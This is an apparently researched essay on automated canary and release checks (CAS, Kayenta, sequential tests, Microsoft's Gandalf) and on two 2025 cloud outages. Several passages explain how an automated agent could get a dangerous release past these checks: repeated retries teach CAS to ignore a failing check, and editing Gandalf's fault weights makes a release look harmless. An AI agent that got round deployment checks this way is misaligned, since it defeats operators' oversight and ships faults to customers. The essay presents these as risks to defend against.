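Metrics from the same service often rise and fall together, so the real figure is probably lower. But CloudKitchens did run into this problem. It first rolled back a release if any check failed, and unreliable metrics caused many needless rollbacks. Its engineers then sorted the checks into three levels. The most reliable checks trigger an immediate rollback, others alert an engineer, and new ones only record their results.

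After this and several other improvements, the system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. It caught 82% more than in the second quarter, while the number of canary releases grew by 28%. To measure accuracy, engineers label a random sample of releases by hand and a language model classifies the rest, so the company relies only partly on human judgment to assess which rollbacks were justified.

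KL and colleagues consider false alarms the largest operational burden of health checks, because engineers soon ignore a check that often fires for no reason. Over one year, Meta reduced its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by improving the default checks and letting teams replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

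Davidovič and Beyer give no comparable figures for CAS. They say it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that Google groups that do not use it have noticeably more. This difference is weak evidence of CAS's effect, because groups that adopt it may be more careful in other ways.

Using fewer metrics reduces false alarms, and Google suggests no more than about a dozen. Requiring stronger evidence before a check fails a release also reduces them. If each of the 20 checks had a false alarm rate of 0.25%, at most 5% of harmless releases would fail. But each check would then need more data to detect the same fault.

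The amount of data can be surprisingly large. To detect a rise in the error rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise, known as the test's power. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the answer is about 23,500 requests in each group. At a false alarm rate of 0.25%, it is about 45,000.

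CAS needs at least five minutes of data, a compromise between releasing quickly and having enough data to reach a conclusion. A canary would have to receive 78 requests a second to collect 23,500 in that time. At one request a second, collecting that many would take six and a half hours. Detecting a larger rise, from 0.1% to 1%, takes only about 1,100 requests. Five minutes is therefore enough to catch serious faults in busy services, but a quiet service can pass because it had too little traffic for any difference to be statistically significant.

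### Kayenta's ranks and scores

Teams outside Google can run similar comparisons with Kayenta, an open-source tool. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* explains that Google and Netflix developed it together from Netflix's internal canary system. It works with Spinnaker, an open-source program for releasing software, and Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes Kayenta's default method.

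Kayenta compares the canary with the baseline, its name for the control, using the Mann–Whitney test, which depends on the order of the readings rather than their size. Suppose four latency readings from the canary are 105, 110, 130 and 140 milliseconds, and four from the baseline are 95, 100, 102 and 108. There are 16 ways to pair a canary reading with a baseline reading, and the canary is slower in 15 of them. If the versions were equally fast, it would be slower in about eight.

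Eight readings can be divided into two groups of four in 70 equally likely ways, and four of those are at least this lopsided in one direction or the other. Chance would therefore produce such a result about 5.7% of the time. Kayenta requires 98% confidence, so this difference would not be significant. With four readings per group, no difference could be, because even a perfect separation happens by chance 2.9% of the time. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 readings per metric and suggests starting with three one-hour runs.

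Because only the order of the readings matters, changing the canary's slowest reading from 140 to 10,000 milliseconds would not affect the result. This prevents one outlier from failing a release, but it also makes the test insensitive to slow requests becoming much slower.

Kayenta then estimates the typical difference between the groups as the median across all the pairs, and calculates a 98% confidence interval for it. A metric fails only if the whole interval is further from zero than a quarter of the estimate. If the estimated slowdown is 20 milliseconds, the metric fails with an interval from 8 to 32 milliseconds, but passes with one from 3 to 37 because that interval comes within 5 milliseconds of zero. Teams can also require a minimum increase. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the minimum is 20% and latency rises by 23%, but the metric passes because the readings vary too much.

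Noisy data make a release more likely to pass. An agent should not treat a pass as evidence that its change is safe, since the test may just have been unable to find a difference.

Kayenta scores a release by dividing the metrics into groups, calculating the percentage that pass in each group, and taking a weighted average. Spinnaker suggests a passing score of 95, so a release with 20 metrics in a single group still passes if one fails. If each metric has an independent 1% false alarm rate, allowing one failure lowers the chance of failing a harmless release from 18% to 1.7%.

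But the one failed metric might be the error rate, and it might reflect a real fault. Kayenta lets teams mark a metric as critical, so that its failure sets the score to zero. If a team marked all 20 as critical, the false alarm rate would return to 18%.

Kayenta can replace missing values with zeros, because a service that has no errors may send no error readings. But if a change broke the canary's error reporting, the canary would also appear to have no errors. Teams can instead treat missing data as a failure, which is safer for metrics that should always be present.

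Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* recommends testing the whole setup by comparing a version with itself, which should always pass, and by releasing a version with a deliberate fault, which should fail. An agent's operators could repeat the first test many times to measure the false alarm rate. With a true rate of 1.7%, they should expect about one run in 60 to fail.

### Looking more than once

A test's 5% false alarm rate applies only to a single check of a release. Twelve independent checks of a harmless release would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. If each check includes all the earlier data, the results are correlated and the figure falls to about 21%, which is still about four times the chosen rate.

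*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that Netflix's developers repeatedly ran Kayenta's tests, which were designed to be run once, in the hope of catching faults early. They had good reason to, because waiting for the planned end of a test leaves customers with a faulty version for longer.

A sequential test allows repeated looks by limiting the total chance of a false alarm. A simple way to limit it to 5% is to allow 3.04% for the first look, 0.76% for the second, 0.34% for the third, and so on. Look n gets 6/(π²n²) of the total, and these fractions never add up to more than 1, however many looks there are.

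Lindon and colleagues use a more efficient version that compares entire distributions. One of their metrics is PlayDelay, the time from a customer pressing play to the video starting. An average could hide much longer waits for the few customers with slow connections. For every delay x, the test estimates the share of plays in each group that start within x. It puts an uncertainty band around each group's estimates and reports a regression as soon as the canary's band is entirely below the control's at some x.

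An ordinary band, which is valid for one look, extends √(ln(2/α) / 2n) above and below the curve, where n is the number of observations and α is the chance that the band misses the true curve. The sequential band, which Howard and Ramdas devised, extends

0.85 × √[(ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n]

With 1,000 observations and α at 5%, the ordinary band extends 4.3 percentage points each way and the sequential band extends 8.7. The sequential test needs about four times as much data for the same precision, but users can check it after every observation.

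Such a test would usually run forever on a harmless release, so Lindon and colleagues added a second stopping rule. The developer chooses the largest difference that would not matter, and the test accepts the release once there is enough evidence that the true difference is smaller. This is stronger evidence of safety than a pass from Kayenta, because too little data delays acceptance, whereas it makes a Kayenta pass easier.

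In one canary at Netflix, the test detected an increase in PlayDelay after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected a drop in the rate of successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both cases come from a high-traffic service, and two successes do not show how often the test misses a regression.

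They also simulated 100 comparisons between identical groups, testing after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. The Mann–Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 comparisons, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, another common test designed to be run once, did so in 64. The sequential test raised none. *Who Drifted* (2026) found a similar gap in monitoring language model evaluations. Repeated uncorrected tests raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of unchanged data streams in two datasets, compared with about 3% for a sequential method.

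These guarantees depend on assumptions about the data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored the errors of forecasting models with a sequential method that assumes the order of the readings carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, the method raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data, it raised alarms in all 135 runs. Real changes could have caused some of these, but the method also raised alarms in all 60 runs of the full forecasting system on artificial data with no change. The automatic response to the alarms made some forecasts much worse. A control group would remove movements that affect both sides, but successive readings from the same machine may still resemble each other.

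Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, correct for this correlation between readings in product experiments at Meta. If every pair of five daily readings has a correlation of 0.5, their formula counts the five as 1.7 independent readings. They also plan a fixed number of looks at the data before a deadline, which wastes less of the error allowance than planning for a test with no end date. On about 2,000 past experiments, their method shortened the average length from 14 days to 8.

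Perini and colleagues recommend having an automated agent enforce the stopping rule, because people often keep collecting data after the rule requires them to stop. If someone ignores a decision to abandon a change, each further check of the data gives the change another chance to pass. An agent does better than a person here only if it cannot restart the test.

### How retries can teach CAS to pass a dangerous release

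For most of its automatic checks, CAS uses how often each check passed in earlier releases instead of a fixed threshold. Recent and similar releases count for more. If the share of passes is at or below a set minimum, CAS predicts that the check will fail next time and ignores the failure, treating it as normal for this service.

Davidovič and Beyer justify this with the example of a new version that takes twice as long to answer each request but does a much better job. CAS would fail it, the developers would try again because they want the slower version, and CAS should eventually accept it. But they warn that someone who keeps retrying a dangerous release can also teach CAS to treat the release's behavior as normal.

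Suppose CAS ignores any check whose share of passes falls below 90%, counting all results equally, and a check has passed 95 times out of 100. An agent releases a version that uses too much memory and retries each time the check fails. After six failures, the share of passes is 95/106, or 89.6%, so CAS ignores the check on the seventh attempt. If recent results counted three times as much as old ones, two failures would be enough. The minimum and the weights are invented, but enough retries would defeat any rule of this kind.

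Davidovič and Beyer expect the risk to decline as people come to trust CAS and investigate failures instead of blindly retrying. That may be true of people, who get tired of repeating a failed release. An agent can easily retry every five minutes, making six attempts in half an hour, and it would not need permission to edit a threshold. The damage could also outlast the release, because CAS would ignore the same fault in later releases until enough new passes had accumulated.

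Trying a different fix each time might not avoid the problem. CAS groups its records by application, so six versions that all used too much memory could have the same effect as six attempts with one version. Six attempts is a realistic number for an agent, since STRATUS often retried five times or more.

Fixed thresholds would prevent this kind of learning but not lucky passes. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, study AI systems that analyze data and repeatedly propose new versions of themselves. If each bad version has an independent probability η of passing, the probability that at least one passes in G attempts is

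1 − (1 − η)^G

If a check misses 10% of harmful releases and its misses are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of six harmful attempts is 47%. Sun and colleagues give each successive attempt a smaller share of a fixed error allowance, in the same 1/n² proportions as the simple sequential test, and use new data every time. A version passes only if the data show with enough confidence that its error rate is below the limit. In their two examples, the rate of false positive decisions reached 9.8% and 18.3% without this validation and stayed below 5% with it.

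They tested versions on simulated data, which are easy to produce, whereas a canary needs real users. But an agent that releases software could follow the same principle and require much stronger evidence for its tenth attempt than for its first. Its operators could also exclude automatic retries from CAS's records, and require a person to approve another attempt after two or three failures. Repeating a check after a NONE result is different, because CAS has not yet passed or failed the release.

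Automatic retries could also corrupt the measurements that people use to improve the checks. Meta judges whether a past rollback was justified partly by whether someone attempted the same change again, since a person who retries has often concluded that the rollback was a false alarm. An agent that retries after every rollback could therefore make a reliable check look too strict.

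## Microsoft's Gandalf: tracing late failures to the right release

Microsoft built Gandalf for Azure, its cloud computing platform, partly to catch faults that appear too late for a canary comparison. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that monitors many releases at once, identifies which, if any, caused a rise in faults, and stops those it classifies as harmful.

### Many releases and a constant background of faults

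At the time, Azure had more than 300 releases a day. About 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one release in a day, and over a fifth of releases took at least 1,000 minutes to roll out. A new fault therefore often had several possible causes.

The fault may also appear in a different component from the one that changed. If a release alters how one service answers another's requests, the second service can fail while the first looks healthy. The fault may also appear late. In one example, the faults became detectable only 32 hours after the release.

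Other faults are unrelated to releases. Around the time of one operating system update, programs failed to start on more than 200 clusters, but they had been failing before the update too. The cause was a defect in the firmware, the software built into the hardware. The number of failed requests also rises and falls with weekly traffic.

Azure already had watchdogs, programs that each check one component for known faults. They caught obvious failures but could miss a fault that was minor in each cluster and serious across all of them. They could also wrongly attribute a background fault to a harmless release.

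### How Gandalf chooses a suspect

Gandalf first groups similar error messages into fault signatures, because a general error code can cover several faults. For each signature, it uses the past 30 days of data to forecast the number of faults each hour. It treats a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast as an anomaly.

Next, it compares the timing of faults and releases on each machine. A fault counts as a vote against every release that reached the machine earlier. It counts as a veto for every release that arrived later, since a release cannot cause a fault that came before it. Gandalf adds up the votes across all machines in four overlapping windows: faults within 1 hour of the release, within 24 hours, within 72 hours, and at any time up to the latest data. Let Pᵢ be the votes in window i, and B the vetoes from faults in the 72 hours before the release. The timing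 score is

S = Σ wᵢ × log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

Only windows with more votes than vetoes count. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A fault in the first hour falls into all four windows, for a total weight of 15, while a fault after 30 hours falls into only the last two, for a total of 3. Li and colleagues had no reliable examples to calculate the weights from, so they chose values that worked well in practice.

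Gandalf then checks where the faults occurred:

share = (machines with the fault that received the release) / (all machines with the fault)

If the share is below 0.8, Gandalf drops that release as a suspect. It blames the remaining release with the highest timing score.

The score also shrinks as a release gets older. Gandalf multiplies it by

0.2 + (e⁻ᵗ − e⁻⁹⁰) / (e⁻¹ − e⁻⁹⁰)

where t is the release's age, apparently in days, since 90 days is the longest that Gandalf monitors a release. The factor is 1.2 on day 1, 0.57 on day 2 and 0.22 on day 5. (Li and colleagues give its maximum as 1, but their settings produce 1.2.) Without this discount, Gandalf might keep blaming an old release whose bug engineers had already fixed, when a newer release was causing the same kind of fault. The drawback is that a fault that really does take a week to develop counts for little against the release that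 caused it.

Finally, a classifier uses the number of clusters, machines and customers the fault affects to decide whether the release can continue. Microsoft trained it on past releases, using feedback from the teams responsible for them. If the classifier rejects the release, Azure's release software stops the rollout and the responsible team gets a ticket with the evidence. Stopping the rollout only keeps the release from reaching more machines, so someone still has to roll back the machines that already have it.

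Teams can also give each fault signature a weight from 0 to 100. They might give 10 to an error that strongly suggests a code bug, and 0 to the reboots expected during an operating system release. In a test on releases from early 2019, the share of harmful releases caught fell by 73.2% when the custom weights for new faults were removed. An agent that could edit the weights could make its own release look harmless.

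### Two releases and one rise in crashes

Suppose a new network driver reaches 20 machines at 9:00 on Monday. A bug in it crashes each machine 30 hours later, at 15:00 on Tuesday. A harmless update to a logging program starts rolling out across the region at noon on Tuesday. Ten of the 20 machines receive it in the hour before they crash, five receive it later that day, and five never do.

A simple before-and-after comparison shows no crashes in the 24 hours before or after the driver release, so the driver passes. It shows no crashes on Tuesday morning and 20 that afternoon, which points to the logging update as the cause. Rolling back that update would leave the faulty driver in place.

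Gandalf's calculation, using natural logarithms and leaving out the age discount, gives a different answer.

| | Network driver | Logging update |
|---|---|---|
| Votes within 1 hour | 0 | 10 |
| Votes within 24 hours | 0 | 10 |
| Votes within 72 hours | 20 | 10 |
| Votes at any time | 20 | 10 |
| Vetoes | 0 | 5 |
| Timing score | (2 + 1) × ln 21 = 9.1 | 15 × ln(6/6) = 0 |
| Share of crashed machines with the release | 100% | 50% |

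The driver has the higher score, and the logging update also fails the 80% test. Without the five vetoes, the update would have scored 36, about four times the driver's score, and only the 80% test would have ruled it out as the cause.

This works because the two releases reached different machines at different times. If the logging update had reached all 20 machines half an hour before they crashed, it would have scored 45.7 with a share of 100%, and Gandalf would have attributed the crashes to it. It would be similarly difficult to tell which change caused a failure if several AI agents changed the same machines within minutes of each other.

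*The EnvDesign Model* (Sathiya and Pandey, 2024) explains that teams typically deploy new versions of several programs at the same time in Azure's early test stages, which makes regressions hard to catch and trace. Most of Gandalf's false alarms came from these stages. Taking the location of faults into account helped considerably. In Gandalf's own tests, adding the 80% test raised precision, the share of alarms that were correct, by 77%. Removing the age discount lowered precision by 58.8%, and removing the vetoes lowered it by 8.7%.

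Gandalf may trace a failure to a release that triggered it but did not contain the bug. In one French region, Gandalf stopped an update to a disk service after the update exposed a bug that another component had introduced. Stopping the update was still useful, and the problem affected only three customer subscriptions.

Attributing a failure to a single change works less well when two changes cause it together. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes such an outage on September 30, 2026. An earlier change had made a networking service process each request more slowly. Then many paused operating system updates resumed at once and flooded the service with requests. Engineers paused the updates after 75 minutes, but the outage ended only when they rolled back the older change, four and a half hours later. A method that favors recent changes would probably have identified only the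 updates as the cause.

### A fast check and a slow one

Gandalf runs two checks on each release. The fast check runs every five minutes, looks only at faults within an hour before or after the release reaches each machine, and takes about five minutes to reach a decision. The slow check runs every hour, covers 30 days, uses more complex analysis, and takes about three hours to reach a decision.

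The fast check is useful because most catastrophic failures on Azure happen within an hour of a release. But its approval is provisional. The two checks disagree mainly because the slow one detects problems that the fast one cannot.

In the driver example, only the slow check could have found the fault. A real update to Azure's network software also failed late, crashing machines between 24 and 72 hours after they received it. An agent that watched for only an hour would have kept the update. The update's script installed new drivers but missed one version of the hardware, leaving old firmware that conflicted with the new drivers. Gandalf identified the right release even though many others were under way in the same clusters.

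The slow check helps most if the release has reached only a few machines when the fault appears. Azure therefore releases changes in stages, starting with test environments and quiet regions. If a release has already reached every machine, the slow check can still identify what to roll back, but too late to protect most customers.

Microsoft also uses a separate system to protect machines that already have a faulty release. Microsoft told TechRepublic, in *Machine learning the AIOps system Azure uses to make the cloud reliable*, that if a release leaks memory, Gandalf stops the rollout while the other system restarts affected machines that have no customers on them. If a machine does have customers, that system moves their running virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) elsewhere.

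### How accurate Gandalf was

Li and colleagues evaluated Gandalf on releases from January to November 2018, a period they describe as eight months. They separate the data plane, the software on servers that host customers' virtual machines, from the control plane, the services that create and manage those virtual machines. Recall is the share of harmful releases that Gandalf caught.

| | Data plane | Control plane |
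|---|---|---|
| What the count covers | 155 critical failures caught | More than 1,200 releases to individual regions |
| Reported precision | 92.4% | 94.9% (37 of 39 alarms correct) |
| Reported recall | 100% | 99.8% (2 harmful releases missed) |

The reported control-plane recall of 99.8% does not match the other numbers. Gandalf caught 37 harmful releases and missed two, which gives a recall of 37/39, or 94.9%, by the usual definition. The 99.8% looks more like the share of approvals that were correct, which would be about 1,159 out of 1,161. That measure is much easier to score highly on, because a check that approved all 1,200 releases would have been right 96.8% of the time without catching any harmful ones.

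The 100% figure for the data plane means only that no bad release caused a high-severity outage. A release that slightly slowed some customers' machines would not have counted as a miss.

The telemetry lacked the information needed to catch the two missed control-plane faults. The logs for one were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component reported general timeouts instead of specific errors, so its failures looked like background noise.

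In one false alarm, Gandalf traced a failure to the wrong release. An update had deleted an important folder without causing immediate faults. A customer's operating system update later failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to this second update.

Whether an alarm counted as true or false presumably depended on the team that investigated it, and teams can be wrong. Gandalf once stopped an update to the service that allocates computing resources because another component was failing. The team said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage. This time the team investigated more thoroughly and found that its update was at fault. If everyone had accepted the team's first answer, a correct alarm would have been counted as false.

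### The regressions that nobody counts

Misses are even harder to confirm than false alarms, because someone has to notice the harm and trace it to a release. Overlooked regressions can only make recall look better than it is. If ten other harmful control-plane releases had gone unnoticed, Gandalf's true recall would have been 37/49, or 76%, but the published result would have been the same.

The overlooked cases are also unlikely to be a random sample. Engineers often discover outages from the same telemetry that Gandalf uses, so a fault that doesn't show up in it is harder both for Gandalf to detect and for anyone to record as a miss.

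Two outages in 2026 show that a faulty release can look healthy for some time. In April, a new version of an Azure networking service contributed to an outage of nearly 12 hours in the eastern United States. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the fault had not appeared in testing or in the other regions that already had the update. Before the outage, an evaluation that scored each region separately would have counted all of those earlier deployments as correct approvals.

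In March, an incompatible setting caused requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model to fail in seven Azure regions. The early rollout stages had too few copies of the model for the fault to show, and the release had reached every region before engineers saw the effect on customers. Microsoft also found that its monitoring treated the resulting errors as customer mistakes, which delayed detection.

To estimate recall properly, engineers would have to examine a large random sample of approved releases. If they checked 100 of the 1,161 approvals closely and found no harmful ones, as many as 3% of all approvals could still be harmful. That would mean about 35 missed regressions and a recall of about 51%. Meta's audit of its health checks could not have been used to estimate recall either, because KL and colleagues sampled only failures and left out harmful changes that had passed.

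Google Cloud recommends testing a canary setup with deliberate faults, but this measures recall only for the kinds of fault that engineers think of. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* suggests monitoring how much people use a service as another precaution, because a problem such as a login page that nobody can get past may produce no complaints or errors.

In the Microsoft presentation *Managing Cloud Health with AIOps*, Cong Chen reports a recall of 98.26% for Brain, another Azure monitoring system, and also lists a "lack of canonical ground truth" among the challenges. Recall can't be known to two decimal places without an agreed way to establish which cases were real.

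### How Azure's release checks have changed

Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* reports that Gandalf had become the default check for releases in many Azure services by 2021. Microsoft later extended it to changes in settings and to releases that gradually use up memory or disk space, according to TechRepublic. Gandalf still cannot trace a bug that exists in both the old and new versions and appears at random, because it has no strong connection to any release. Microsoft looks for such bugs by deliberately causing failures and checking that the system handles them.

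Azure also does more testing before a release reaches production, using a system called AzQualify to compare the old and new versions in a separate test environment. Sathiya and Pandey developed a method for choosing test machines that cover the important combinations of hardware, virtual machine type and operating system. This could catch faults like the one in the network update that missed a hardware version. The separate environment also reduces the attribution problem, because fewer unrelated changes happen there at the same time.

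Azure now receives more than 15,000 updates a day, according to Xu (2025) in *AIOps Unleashed*, which lists automatic health checks for releases among Brain's functions. Brain combines telemetry with a record of which services depend on each other and which releases are in progress. Microsoft's *Meet Brain the AI system behind Azure reliability* says Brain can pause harmful rollouts, but gives no figures for how often those decisions are right. It also says that customers sometimes report a problem before Microsoft's own systems detect it.

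Microsoft argues that AI agents need a shared view like this, because agents that each investigate from raw signals would reach confident but conflicting conclusions. Gandalf's method supports at least part of this argument, since an agent that sees only its own change cannot compare it with other possible causes of a failure. Every agent should therefore record what it changed, where and when.

Even with such records, finding the right release can take hours. On September 29, 2026, an update to an internal service in Sweden cleared the service's stored data, and traffic to a second service rose to about 20 times the normal level. Requests to AI models in the region began to fail 25 minutes after the update started. Engineers reviewed recent releases of the Azure OpenAI Service that morning, but the update to the internal service had caused the failures. Microsoft made that connection nearly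 seven hours after the update began, when service had already recovered.

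## Two outages whose faults were absent when metrics looked healthy

Even Gandalf's slow analysis, which looks back over 30 days, can't detect a fault until it produces symptoms. In two 2025 outages, the metrics could look healthy while the fault was already in place. Google Cloud's fault lay dormant until a particular input arrived two weeks after the release. Cloudflare's fault was intermittent, coming and going every few minutes.

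### Google Cloud: two weeks between release and crash

Google checks requests to its cloud services against quotas, which limit how much each customer can use. A program called Service Control does this in every region, using policies from a database in that region. Google copies new policies to all regions almost instantly.

According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added new quota checks to Service Control on May 29, 2025, and released them region by region. A policy with blank fields would make the new code try to use a value that did not exist, crashing the whole program. No policy reached that part of the code during the rollout, so each region looked healthy and the release moved on to the next.

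At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database. It reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed everywhere and kept crashing as it restarted. Requests failed for dozens of products, including Gmail, Google Meet and cloud storage. In a shorter report, Google (2025) puts the start of the outage at 10:49 and attributes the policy to an automated quota update.

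Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The release included a "red button" to turn off the new checks. It was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. All regions but one had recovered by 12:48. In the remaining region, the restarting programs caused an overload that continued after its cause was gone. Google gives that region's recovery time as up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the full report and three hours in the shorter one. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m.

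Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status page depended on the systems that had failed. Some customers also lost their own monitoring, which ran on Google Cloud, so an agent relying on that monitoring would have had no readings.

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to:

- let requests through when a quota check fails
- spread global data gradually, with time to detect problems
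- put changes to critical programs behind switches that start in the off position
- improve its testing of error handling
- add random delays between retries to prevent overload
- keep monitoring available when its cloud is down

### Why the staged release showed nothing wrong

*Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares the bug to a land mine that nobody stepped on during the rollout. The metrics were accurate because the service was working normally. A canary comparison would also have passed the release, since the old and new versions behaved the same until the blank policy arrived.

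A staged release limits damage only while some regions still have the old version. If the blank policy had arrived when only one region had the new code, only that region would have crashed, and comparing it with the others would have pointed to the release. By June 12, every region had the same code and received the same policy, so no region was left on the old version for comparison.

Brooker (2022), in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, shows how much availability a service loses when its machines fail together. If two machines are each down for one month a year and either can do all the work, the service is available 99.3% of the time when they fail independently, but 92% when they always fail together. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), considers software releases one of the main causes of such simultaneous failures.

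A before-and-after comparison on June 12 would have pointed to the policy, although the outage required both the policy and the bug in the code. Removing the policy might have restored service, but the bug would have remained, and another policy with blank fields could have triggered it again.

### How long the observation window would have to be

Suppose triggers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and an agent watches for a time T after its change. Divide the window into n short pieces. Each has a probability of about λT/n of containing a trigger, so the probability that none does is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). The probability that the window catches at least one trigger is therefore

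P = 1 − e^(−λT)

For a trigger that arrives every 14 days on average, the results are:

| Observation window | Chance of catching the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.3% |
| 12 hours | 3.5% |
| 1 day | 7% |
| 7 days | 39% |
| 14 days | 63% |
| 42 days | 95% |

An agent that waits for the average interval will still miss the trigger more than a third of the time. The true average for Google's bug is unknown. Hochstein asks how often policies change and whether this was the first change since the release, but Google answers neither question in its report. Statistically, a single wait of 14 days is compatible with an average anywhere from about four days to 18 months.

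According to Graphite, AWS typically waits at least one hour after each release stage that updates a single machine or other small unit, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and at least two to four hours after each later group. These waits are much longer than the five minutes of data that Google's CAS requires, but even a 12-hour wait would probably miss a trigger that occurs every two weeks.

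Waiting longer also delays improvements and security fixes, and Brooker points out that attackers may learn about a flaw at the same time as the operator. A team that releases a new version every day and watches each one for 42 days has 42 releases under observation at once, which makes a new fault harder to trace.

Waiting reveals nothing if nobody uses the new code, so AWS also lets teams require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function. If one request in 10,000 triggers a fault, 100 requests have only a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 requests. No number of requests would have triggered Google's bug without the right kind of policy.

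Brooker also mentions coverage, which for software usually means how much of the code has run. An agent could use it to check whether its healthy readings are evidence about the change. If the new code has never run, the agent should treat those readings like a NONE from CAS, not as a pass.

### Cloudflare: a network that kept recovering

Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the request traits it considers. In November 2025, a database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network within seconds so that it could respond quickly to new bots.

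At 11:05 UTC on November 18, engineers changed the access permissions on the database. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the query then had access to a second set of tables and listed features more than once. The model normally used about 60 features, and the program that read the file had room for 200. The new file contained more than 200, so the program failed.

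The engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed and recovered as bad and good files arrived. Once every part had the update, all the files were bad and the network stayed down.

Updating the database in stages was meant as a precaution, but it made the fault intermittent. Comparing updated and unchanged database machines would probably not have helped, because the database itself was working. The harm appeared in a different system, which received files from both groups.

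Prince's text gives 11:20 as the start of the outage, while the timeline in the same post gives 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Internal errors do not usually clear up by themselves, so the recoveries made engineers suspect an attack, and there had been several large ones recently. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other infrastructure, then went down by coincidence, and some engineers took this as further evidence of an attack.

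The first visible symptom was slow or failed responses from Workers KV, a data storage service, so engineers tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05, they reduced the impact by making Workers KV and a login service bypass the failing program. By 13:37, they were confident that the feature file was responsible. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had sent a good one to the whole network by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but Prince's timeline has three hours between the first customer errors and the main recovery.

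Error rates missed some of the harm. An older version of Cloudflare's proxy did not fail on the bad file, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots could have turned away many real visitors. An agent that moved all traffic back to the older version would have seen errors fall while this problem spread to more sites.

### How much a healthy reading proves

Suppose half the files are bad, and during a failure an agent undoes an unrelated change. The next file has a 50% chance of being good, in which case the network recovers and the undo seems to have worked. If the agent tries three useless repairs, checking each against a new file, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will seem to work. Prince does not report that such a coincidence misled Cloudflare's engineers.

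A correct undo could also appear not to work. If engineers had reversed the database change during a failure, the network could have kept using the bad file until the next file arrived, up to five minutes later. An agent that checked after one minute might have concluded that the database was not responsible.

Repeated readings help with both problems. If half of all readings look healthy while the fault is still there, the chance of n independent healthy readings in a row is 0.5ⁿ, or about 3% for five readings. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its undo fixed the fault. One healthy reading should raise that to 46%, and five should raise it to 93%.

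Faults that appear less often take more readings to rule out. Early in the database update, perhaps only 10% of the files were bad. The chance of getting five healthy readings in a row would then be 59% even if the undo had done nothing. Lowering that chance to about 3% would take 33 files, or 2 hours 45 minutes.

These calculations assume that the readings are independent. Sixty readings taken five seconds apart could all reflect the same Cloudflare file, so they would provide about as much evidence as one reading. Checking a hundred data centers at the same moment would not help either, because they all received the same file.

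*Intermittently Failing Tests in the Embedded Systems Domain* (2020) models such results as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next result depends on the current one. Let s be the probability that a reading is the same as the one before. If the fault remains and the first reading has an even chance of being healthy, the probability of n healthy readings in a row is

0.5 × sⁿ⁻¹

With s = 0.5, the readings are independent, and the chance of five healthy ones in a row is 3%. With s = 0.9, the chance is 33%, and an agent would need 28 healthy readings in a row to be as sure as it would be after five independent ones. An agent can estimate s by counting how often past readings repeated or changed. But the estimate becomes outdated if the fault changes, as it did at Cloudflare when more of the database began producing bad files.

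Several different checks may add less evidence than they seem to. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examines 810 software tests that sometimes failed even though nobody had changed the code, using 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 projects. Three quarters of these tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. The most common causes were network problems and unstable external services. If 13 checks depend on the same network connection, they can all pass while that connection is briefly working.

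Recording where each file came from would be more useful. Suppose that of six files, the three from updated database machines failed and the three from other machines worked. If the update were unrelated to the failures, the chance that the three bad files were exactly those from the updated machines would be only 1 in 20. Cloudflare produced six files every half hour, so engineers with such a record might have found the cause well before 13:37.

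### Triggering the fault on purpose

Running the new code deliberately is usually a better way to find a dormant fault than waiting for something to trigger it. AWS (2021) describes tests that send invalid input to a service and check that it returns a suitable error. Some teams also use fuzz tests, which automatically generate many inputs to see whether any cause a failure.

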